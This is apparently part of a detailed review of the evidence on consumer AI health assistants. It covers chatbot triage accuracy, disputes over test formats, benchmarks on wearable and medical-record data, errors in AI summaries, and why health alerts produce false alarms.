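The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. For comparison, the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

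| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language model playing the patient, with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Person without a chatbot | Better than with one | About the same as with one |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its answers, compared with about a third for chatbot users, so its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

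On their own, the chatbots identified the conditions almost perfectly, so nearly all of the lost accuracy in naming conditions came from their conversations with users. But the chatbots alone chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time, so even a person who followed their advice exactly would often have sought the wrong care. GPT-4o, the best of them, was right 64.7% of the time.

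### Where the information got lost

In conversations with real people, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the full scenario. Some of the necessary facts therefore did not reach the chatbots in the conversations. People also left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

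Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important details. Seven of those 16 people added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

People also had trouble picking the right suggestion. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

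The chatbots were partly at fault. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial has limits. Its participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients can notice and report details that the scenarios leave out, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it's hard to say whether they would do better or worse. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help answer that, but no such repeat appears to have been published.

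The simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. Their scores for naming conditions in a given scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants. This is a reason to be cautious about any consumer claim based on simulated conversations, including Microsoft's work on simulated diagnosis.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Of the commercial products that have been independently tested, ChatGPT Health is the most similar to Copilot Health. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it two days after its launch in January 2026. They wanted to know how well it handled triage, especially how often it under-triaged, or advised too little urgency.

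For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. The team ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, which gave 960 answers. Between runs they varied the patient's race and sex, an obstacle such as missing insurance, and a remark from a friend or relative. According to the study's records, ChatGPT Health was running on gpt-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

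Three doctors on the team independently used published guidelines to set the correct urgency for each vignette, and they agreed closely. The table covers the half of the vignettes that had one right answer. In the other half, two neighboring urgency levels were acceptable.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
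| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

ChatGPT Health sent none of the people who could stay at home to an emergency room. It advised most of them to book an ordinary appointment, which takes time and money but is rarely dangerous. Its mistakes in emergencies are more worrying. In 33 of 64 answers, it advised someone who needed a hospital immediately to see a doctor within a day or two.

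That 52% figure, which many news reports repeated, comes from just two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, accounted for the rest. The team also tested four classic emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers on these right, according to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper.

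Pooling all six emergencies would lower the miss rate to 17%, but that figure is no more reliable as an estimate for real users, because it depends just as much on which illnesses the researchers chose. The contrast between the two groups is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with unmistakable symptoms but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, its answers mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

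The ketoacidosis vignette was also borderline. The patient's blood pH was 7.31, just above the usual diagnostic cutoff of 7.3. Advising someone with type 1 diabetes and those results to wait a day or two would still be risky.

### A friend's reassurance

Some vignettes included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", while others had a false alarm instead. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, such remarks raised the share of answers with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%.

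Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40, and eight of the 40 changes occurred without any remark. Almost all of the changed answers that followed a remark were still medically acceptable. In the more serious vignettes with one right answer, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that an irrelevant comment can sway answers in borderline cases, but not that a relative's reassurance made ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

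### The argument over multiple-choice answers

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompts did differ from ordinary use by requiring ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

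The journal's reviewers had raised this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that clean, complete descriptions were, if anything, easier than real messages, so they expected performance in real use to be no better. One reviewer also pointed out that the 960 answers were not really 960 separate tests, since changing the patient's race or sex hardly affected the result.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera disagreed in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). They argued that real users leave things out but can also answer follow-up questions, so nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger. To test the format, they partly repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models from early 2026. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia.

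Their clearest result comes from an asthma case that they gave to each model 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct when it had to pick a letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the five models gave correct advice that was recorded as a miss only because of the letters. This is a serious problem for the 52% figure, most of which came from asthma.

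It does not clear ChatGPT Health, though. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used Mount Sinai's original prompts, letters included, GPT-5.2 recognized both emergencies every time, so the format does not always cause failure. Claude Opus 4.6 got only seven of 16 right on asthma and nine of 16 on ketoacidosis with the same prompts. Removing the restrictions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others.

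Across all 17 scenarios, patient-style messages with free answers raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the free answers. The most reasonable conclusion is that 52% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and that no better estimate exists yet. Mount Sinai plans further tests, including tests of children's care and medication safety, according to its *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

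### Whether later models do better

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on mental health in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They tested models from eight companies, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, on 112 invented cases. The models again chose one of four levels of urgency. They rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, always by one level. All their other mistakes overstated the urgency, and accuracy across the four levels ranged from 42% to 72%.

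Newer models were not consistently better. In the four model families where the researchers could compare an older version with a newer one, the results were mixed:

| Model family | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Change in emergencies recognized (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 | 0 |
| Grok | +6.8 | +4.2 |

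A newer model in Copilot Health would therefore not guarantee safer triage. The low rate of missed emergencies is encouraging, but each message contained every fact needed for the decision and was typically more than 560 words long. Few people give a chatbot that much detail, especially in a crisis.

Two of the researchers on this study work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for 50 clinicians to rate the cases as part of its normal product development. Copilot was not among the 15 chatbots tested. Microsoft evidently has the material to run the same test on Copilot Health, and the result would be useful.

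The few tests that name Copilot are old. *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage*, a trade summary of one comparison, reports that ChatGPT-o1 ranked first on triage, followed by a close group of Copilot, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2. The models date from around the start of 2025. The result suggests that ordinary Copilot was competitive then, but it provides very little evidence about Copilot Health.

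Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Healthcare Dive in March that Microsoft was seriously concerned about triage errors like those in the Mount Sinai test and that the company evaluates safety in several layers. Microsoft has not published a rate of missed emergencies for Copilot Health.

### Triage with real patients

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. These ranges give only a rough idea of error rates outside invented cases, because the studies defined errors differently and the tools were not general chatbots like Copilot. None of the studies reported serious harm from the AI's advice.

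Even good advice may have no effect. In one study in the review, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but others probably decided to wait.

Google also studied its diagnostic chatbot AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported results in March for 100 urgent care patients, two more than in the October version. AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, included the final diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

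Doctors who compared the plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation.

This is much better than the Oxford result, but the patients' task was easier. AMIE led them through a structured interview, and afterwards a doctor corrected any mistakes. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The clinicians also saw AMIE's list before the visit, which could have made the final diagnosis more likely to match it. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that using AMIE helped patients.

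### Arriving better prepared

Microsoft's main claim for Copilot Health is that people who use it should arrive at appointments better prepared, a more modest aim than diagnosis or triage. Family physician Lin criticized AI health tools in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* but listed preparing questions for a doctor among their low-stakes uses. A poor question does much less harm than poor triage, which can be fatal.

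Doctors were trying to prepare patients for consultations long before chatbots, usually with a printed list of questions or a short coaching session. A 2007 Cochrane review by Kinnersley and colleagues pooled 33 randomized trials of such methods. Patients asked slightly more questions and were slightly more satisfied, but neither their anxiety nor the length of the consultation clearly changed.

A chatbot could improve on a printed list because it can adapt the questions to the person. Google tested this in its health app between November 2025 and May 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One answered health questions and kept a summary. The other followed a set routine in which it asked about the visit and the patient's history, explained what to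 expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

| Measure | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with a routine |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Doctors rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Patient raised the prepared topics at the visit | 69.2% | 71.7% |

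Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The routine clearly made people feel more prepared, but the trial doesn't establish whether it changed the appointment, because only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician, 13 of them from the plain chatbot's group. Both groups used AI, so the trial also can't show whether either chatbot works better than preparing with pen and paper.

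The participants were also a selected group. Google randomized 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis. More than 40% of the conversations ended before the preparation was complete.

Tan and colleagues also found no significant link between how patients felt about a conversation and how doctors rated it. If Microsoft reported that Copilot Health users felt well prepared, that would be useful to know, but it would not show that their preparation was medically sound. The difference between the two chatbots also matters for Copilot Health. Microsoft says the tool helps people prepare, but doesn't say whether it takes them through a routine or only answers their questions.

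The strongest evidence of an effect on appointments comes from China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centers. Before the visit, some patients used PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who didn't use it. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

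PreA saved time for doctors, but *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a later review, noted that patients spent about 3.5 minutes using it, so their total time went up. In the control group, the specialist's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any written history would have been an improvement.

PreA's result may not apply to Copilot Health. American primary care visits usually last 15 to 20 minutes, and the doctor often already has a file on the patient. PreA also sent its report straight to the specialist, while Microsoft describes a tool that helps the patient. A patient who arrives with ten questions and a printed summary could easily make the visit longer. Two planned trials will measure how consultation time is affected by AI-written plain-language versions of medical documents, which are close to what Copilot Health offers. Their protocol, *Layperson-Friendly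 AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, predicts little change and possibly a decrease.

None of these AI trials has shown an effect on patients' health. Tan and colleagues called for studies of clinical outcomes, and the PreA trial's main measures were consultation time and ratings.

### How connected records could change the results

In the Oxford trial, the chatbots had only what people typed. A tool with access to records could fill some of those gaps, such as a past illness or a medicine the user forgot to mention. Copilot Health could find Ruth's prednisone this way, for example. But records can't show a headache that began an hour ago, and that kind of fact can determine whether someone needs an ambulance. They also don't help when people get a correct suggestion and pass over it. More data could make that problem worse if it leads the tool to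 suggest more possibilities.

The Mount Sinai test is more directly relevant because half of its vignettes included medical findings. Adding these findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because it recommended fewer needless doctor visits. For a sore throat, for example, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms alone, and in none when the vignette included a negative strep test.

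The findings did not help ChatGPT Health with emergencies. It sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency room in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone, but in only 11 of 16 when it also had the lab results. Some of the wrong answers called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring. The numbers are small, and the difference across the two emergencies combined could be due to chance. Still, a tool that reads medical records could plausibly fail this way, since most people's records contain many normal results.

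ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers to a patient who described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the vignette also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The effect wasn't consistent, because in another scenario the banner appeared more often with test results than without. Still, a company can't test its crisis warnings only on people who haven't connected any health data.

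Even these vignettes were easier to interpret than a real record. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health a short list of relevant results with their normal ranges. Copilot Health has to find the relevant results among years of notes from several clinics, and some of those notes may be missing.

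## Tests on personal records and wearable data

Copilot Health's main promise depends on reading the user's data correctly. Gross and colleagues wrote that it would turn records, wearable data and health history into "a coherent story", for example by connecting broken sleep with its causes. Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial that checks whether it can. The Next Web described early expert reaction to the launch as cautious, but those comments were not test results. The closest evidence comes from tests of rival products and of language models working with real people's data.

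### One reporter's Apple Watch history

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published his account, as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). When he first asked for recommendations and warning signs, ChatGPT Health praised his sleep and activity but told him to ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and later asked Claude similar questions.

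| Assistant and question | Grade |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, watch data only | F |
| ChatGPT Health, after he connected his medical records | D |
| ChatGPT Health, same question asked repeatedly | From F to B |
| Claude, first answer | C |
| Claude, same question asked repeatedly | From C to B− |

Fowler's doctor rejected the F and thought Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who studies AI in medicine, called the assessment "baseless". He objected that it relied on two uncertain watch readings, heart-rate variability and an estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Claude graded the VO2 max estimate D+ and also gave it too much weight.

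ChatGPT Health also failed to retain Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs between conversations. It had his recent blood tests but did not always use them.

OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbot answers naturally vary and that Claude offers general context for health data. Both companies said their tools were not meant to provide clinical assessments.

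A trial with one healthy man can't give an error rate. Medicine has no standard letter grade for the heart, so it is hard to prove any single grade wrong. The swings between grades are stronger evidence of error, because Fowler's heart did not change between questions and an F and a B cannot both be right. OpenAI may have reduced these swings by the time it released the product more widely in July.

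The trial is weaker evidence that the chatbots missed something. Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, and neither chatbot had suggested it. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asked whether a man at such low risk needed the test.

Fowler got better results from narrower requests. He liked using ChatGPT Health to plot his data and to see how his activity changed after he had children. Software can handle those requests by calculation, while answering "How am I doing?" also requires judging which readings matter.

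### Larger tests on wearable data

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the Korean university KAIST, is the most detailed recent test. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the data of 200 real people. Each person's file had blood results and daily readings, such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate, for up to 500 days. Some questions required a calculation, such as how long a reading took to return to normal, and others required interpreting what a pattern meant for the person's health. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

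| Model | All questions | Calculation | Health interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 25.3% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4, able to run code | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |

The weakest of the 14 models, a small open model, scored 19.6%. All except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at interpretation than at calculation. An assistant could therefore wrongly calculate that a user's resting heart rate has fallen, then correctly explain what a fall means.

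Lee and colleagues also found that several models relied on what is usually true of people. They asked the models how strongly two readings moved together in one person's data. Some pairs, such as steps and calories burned through activity, are linked almost by definition. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress, the link varies from person to person. GPT-5.4 got 63.2% right on the first kind and 15.0% on the second, even though the researchers chose equally strong links for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, with 98.2% and 94.2%.

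Copilot Health promises to explain broken sleep. If its explanation is that stress is disturbing a user's sleep, the user can't easily tell whether this came from their data or from general knowledge, because the explanation sounds personal and is often true.

In the main comparison, the models had to work through long tables of numbers without a calculator, which made the test harder than real use. But Lee and colleagues also made it easier by keeping only strong, stable patterns, so that every question had a definite answer. Real data often show no clear pattern, and a good assistant has to recognize that. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may score higher.

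Google tested whether a model checks that it has enough data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built on Gemini 2.0. One part plans an analysis and writes the code for it, another supplies medical knowledge, and a third acts as a coach. The researchers used data from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users who also filled in questionnaires and took blood tests.

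For a vague question such as "Am I getting more fit?", the system first had to choose what to measure and over what period. Its plans earned 75.6% of the available points, compared with 53.7% for Gemini alone. The largest gain was in checking for missing or insufficient data, for example whether four nights of sleep data were enough to show a trend. The system scored 66.5% on this, compared with 5.3% for Gemini alone. An automated grader gave these scores, though it agreed closely with human experts when the researchers checked it.

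Good plans did not always lead to correct results. Software engineers and data scientists wrote 173 checks for code based on 25 well-rated plans. The system passed 75.5% of the checks at the first attempt and 79.0% within five attempts, while Gemini alone passed 58.4% at the first attempt. Most of Gemini's errors were in handling data, such as missing values.

Five doctors then compared health summaries written from 30 participants' wearable data, blood results and questionnaires. They rated about 65% of the full system's summaries useful or very useful for someone about to see a clinician, compared with 30% of those from Gemini alone. They rated 20% of the full system's summaries not useful. Heydari and colleagues stressed that their work was research and did not describe any Google product.

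*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024), an earlier Google project, reported that a model that plans and runs code in steps did better than one reasoning over numbers in text. It used more than 4,000 questions, but Lee and colleagues noted that its objective scoring relied on simulated users. Systems that use tools still make some simple mistakes. In *VitalAgent* (2026), a test with 1,305 questions, one gave 53 wrong answers about a person's highest heart rate over a period.

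### Questions and summaries from medical records

Medical records pose a different problem because the assistant has to find the right entry before it can interpret it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tested this on records in FHIR, the format that HealthEx uses for its direct connections. Models often searched the wrong type of record, and they also made mistakes after retrieving the right data. For lab results, they often searched for the test's written name instead of its standard code, so they missed results that a laboratory had labelled differently. For example, an HbA1c result might appear as "glycated hemoglobin".

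Tests of summaries reveal other errors. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that lets clinicians ask several language models about a patient's record. The study used software to check ChatEHR's summaries for claims that the record did not support (hallucinations) and claims that it contradicted (inaccuracies). Other studies have also looked for important facts that a summary leaves out (omissions). *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4, and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and cited two earlier evaluations.

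| Summaries | Who or what found the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 719 from ChatEHR, autumn 2025 | Software | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| 147 AI summaries of patient charts | Clinicians | 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in total |
| 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Clinicians | Omissions in 47%, hallucinations in 42% |
| 25 Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries of hospital stays | Clinicians, from a list of possible omissions | 5.6 omissions per summary |

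The rates differ so much partly because the studies used different methods. Shah and colleagues' software checked only what a summary contained, so it could not detect omissions. Lin and colleagues gave their clinicians specific sentences to consider, which probably explains much of why they found 5.6 omissions per summary when clinicians reviewing the 147 chart summaries found 0.3. Someone reading a summary without such a list will probably miss many omissions. Clinicians also disagree about what a summary needs to include.

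The errors in ChatEHR's summaries often involved details that change the meaning of a record. In the pilot, reviewers mostly found events in the wrong order, confused lab values or vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, and misunderstood plans, such as heart tests described instead of lung tests. Errors were unevenly spread across the 719 later summaries, half of which had at most one unsupported or contradicted claim.

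Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, reviewers noted 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. One AI summary wrongly attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to worsening disease. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose.

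A search of the whole record can also find information that people have missed. In one anecdote, a ChatEHR user described a biopsy that doctors could not classify after almost 70 laboratory stains. The user said ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led a specialist to identify the cancer.

Stanford's users were trained clinicians, and the hospital had told them to verify the answers. Patients usually know their own history better than a new doctor does, but they may not notice when a summary confuses two blood tests.

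### How correct data can produce a wrong answer

Some mistakes come from errors in the data the model receives. An Apple Watch measures pulse and movement, and Apple's software uses them to estimate VO2 max. A laboratory measures it directly, with a treadmill and a mask. Both results use the same unit, so a model can easily compare a watch estimate with a chart made for laboratory results. Independent researchers cited in Fowler's column found that Apple's estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. In a made-up example, a man's true value is 38, his watch shows 33, and a chart puts the limit for poor fitness at 35. An assistant will call him unfit because of the error in the estimate.

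Changing watches can create a false trend in heart rate data. Fowler saw large swings in his resting heart rate whenever he changed watches, which may also explain the "notable increase" that ChatGPT Health flagged for him to discuss with his doctor. An old watch might show an average of 64 beats per minute for three years, and its replacement might show 59 from the first day. A line drawn through all the readings would slope down, and a model might attribute the drop to better fitness. To avoid this, the software must track which device took each reading and compare readings from the same device. Microsoft does not say whether Copilot Health does this.

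Outdated medicine lists cause a similar problem in medical records. Suppose Ruth's family clinic copies prednisone onto its list in July. In September, her joint clinic stops the drug and updates its own list, but the family clinic does not. In December, Copilot Health could find the drug listed as current and blame it for a rise in blood sugar that has another cause. A good assistant would notice that the lists differ and ask Ruth whether she still takes prednisone.

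Little research seems to directly address how often outdated medicine lists mislead health assistants. A related study tested 20 language models with false medical information. According to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media conversations. This is a particular concern for a tool built to read official records.

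Models can be good at finding such errors when asked to look for them. Targeted Oncology (2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the mistakes researchers had planted in complex, simulated cancer discharge summaries, while cancer specialists found 47.8% on average. A model may therefore accept a wrong entry while answering a question but catch it in a separate check.

Duplicate records can make weak evidence look strong. HealthEx may reach the same hospital both directly and through TEFCA, so one lab result could arrive twice. If software fails to match the copies, a single high potassium reading may look like two. Doctors often repeat a test after an unexpected result before acting on it, so a duplicate could make an error look like a confirmed finding. Missing records have the opposite effect, as when Copilot Health cannot access records from the clinic that prescribed Ruth's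 prednisone.

Long records add another risk, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. About 65% of ChatEHR queries involved at least 120,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which is very roughly 90,000 words. When a record is too long for the chosen model, ChatEHR splits it and processes the parts separately. If an old drug allergy is in one part and a new prescription is in another, the software will miss the conflict unless it later combines the information from both.

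Lee and colleagues removed the older data from the wearable files and asked Claude Opus 4.6 questions that depended on those data, such as whether a reading was unusual for that person. The model's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 39.8%.

### Which remedies work

The evidence is strongest for letting the model calculate with code. This raised GPT-5.4's overall score on real wearable data by 20 percentage points, and its score on questions that combined several kinds of reading from 45.7% to 76.5%. Giving the model charts instead of numbers reduced its overall score to 36.6% or less. With code, the model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Code also can't correct faulty readings. For example, it will calculate a precise trend from two watches' data even if the watches measure differently.

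Links to the original entry help users check statements about themselves. Stanford tested such links in a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that summarized hospital stays with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to epocrates. The software drafted each summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked every statement to its source note. Stanford University (2026) reported that doctors used the summaries although they could ignore them. Feedback on 100 summaries still included reports of some omissions, which links can't reveal because there is no statement to link from.

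*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes the work of finding evidence in long, repetitive notes as a central barrier to clinicians' use of AI summaries. Microsoft says Copilot Health's answers link to medical sources, but does not describe links to the exact record entry behind a statement about the user.

To detect omissions in AI summaries, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 past hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include. A language model then checked whether a new AI summary covered the most important sentences. Clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each of 25 summaries and confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead of the trained model. The check cost between 3 and 13 cents and took less than 20 seconds,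 so a consumer service could probably afford it. But the researchers trained the model on hospital doctors' choices, and patients may need different facts.

None of these tests shows that the remedies improve anyone's health. Microsoft has not said whether Copilot Health calculates trends with code or looks for omissions.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Microsoft's simulated cases could not measure false alarms, which depend on both how common a disease is and how accurate the assistant is. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people use a health assistant, and 100 of them (1%) have a certain condition. The assistant alerts 90% of those who have it and wrongly alerts 5% of those who don't.

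That produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, because 5% of 9,900 healthy people is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, so the positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that turn out to be right, is about 15%. The result depends heavily on how common the condition is:

| Share of users with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | People with the condition who get no alert |
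|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 |

The same software can therefore be useful in a heart clinic but a nuisance in a general app. At a prevalence of 1%, reducing false alarms raises the positive predictive value more than catching every case does. If the assistant found all 100 people with the condition, the value would rise only to 17%, but if it wrongly alerted 1% of healthy people instead of 5%, the value would rise to 48%.

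An assistant that repeatedly checks a person's data also has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly alerted 5% of healthy people each month, and each month's errors were independent, about 46% would get at least one false alarm within a year. Real errors tend to recur in the same people, so the actual share would be lower, though still above 5%.

### Results for heart-rhythm alerts

Smartwatches can alert wearers to possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. These alerts come from purpose-built software in the watch, not from a language model. In the Apple Heart Study, 419,297 people wore a watch for a median of 117 days, and 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. Researchers mailed these people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of those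 450 people, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a review.

The review also gives a positive predictive value of 84% for alerts that occurred while the patch was recording. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a patch worn days after an alert may miss a real case, and the 34% figure may therefore understate how many of the original alerts were right. The 84% figure is not the chance that a later test will confirm a person's first alert.

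Both figures are well above the 15% in the invented example, although the Apple study's participants had a mean age of only 41. This is mainly because Apple set a strict threshold. Its software required five of six one-minute pulse checks within 48 hours to be irregular, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. Fitbit required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, and about 1% of the people in its large study received an alert.

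Strict thresholds reduce false alarms but can miss short episodes. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* notes that nobody knows what share of cases these watches catch in different groups of people.

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports on the EQUAL trial in the Netherlands, which randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. The watch group also recorded their heart rhythm when they had symptoms or received an alert. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the usual-care group.

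TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that at least one of these recordings initially suggested atrial fibrillation in 37 people and that doctors confirmed it in 20 of them, a positive predictive value of 54%. The other 17 were false alarms, about 9% of the participants without new atrial fibrillation. That rate is higher than in the invented example, but the positive predictive value was still much better than 15% because almost one in ten participants had the condition.

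The share of alerts that are correct depends on more than prevalence. In the Apple Heart Study, the patches confirmed atrial fibrillation in 35% of people aged 65 and over who had received an alert. This was almost the same share as overall, although the condition is much more common at that age. Older people also have more harmless extra heartbeats, which may cause more false alarms. The calculation above assumes the same error rate in every group, which may not be true in practice.

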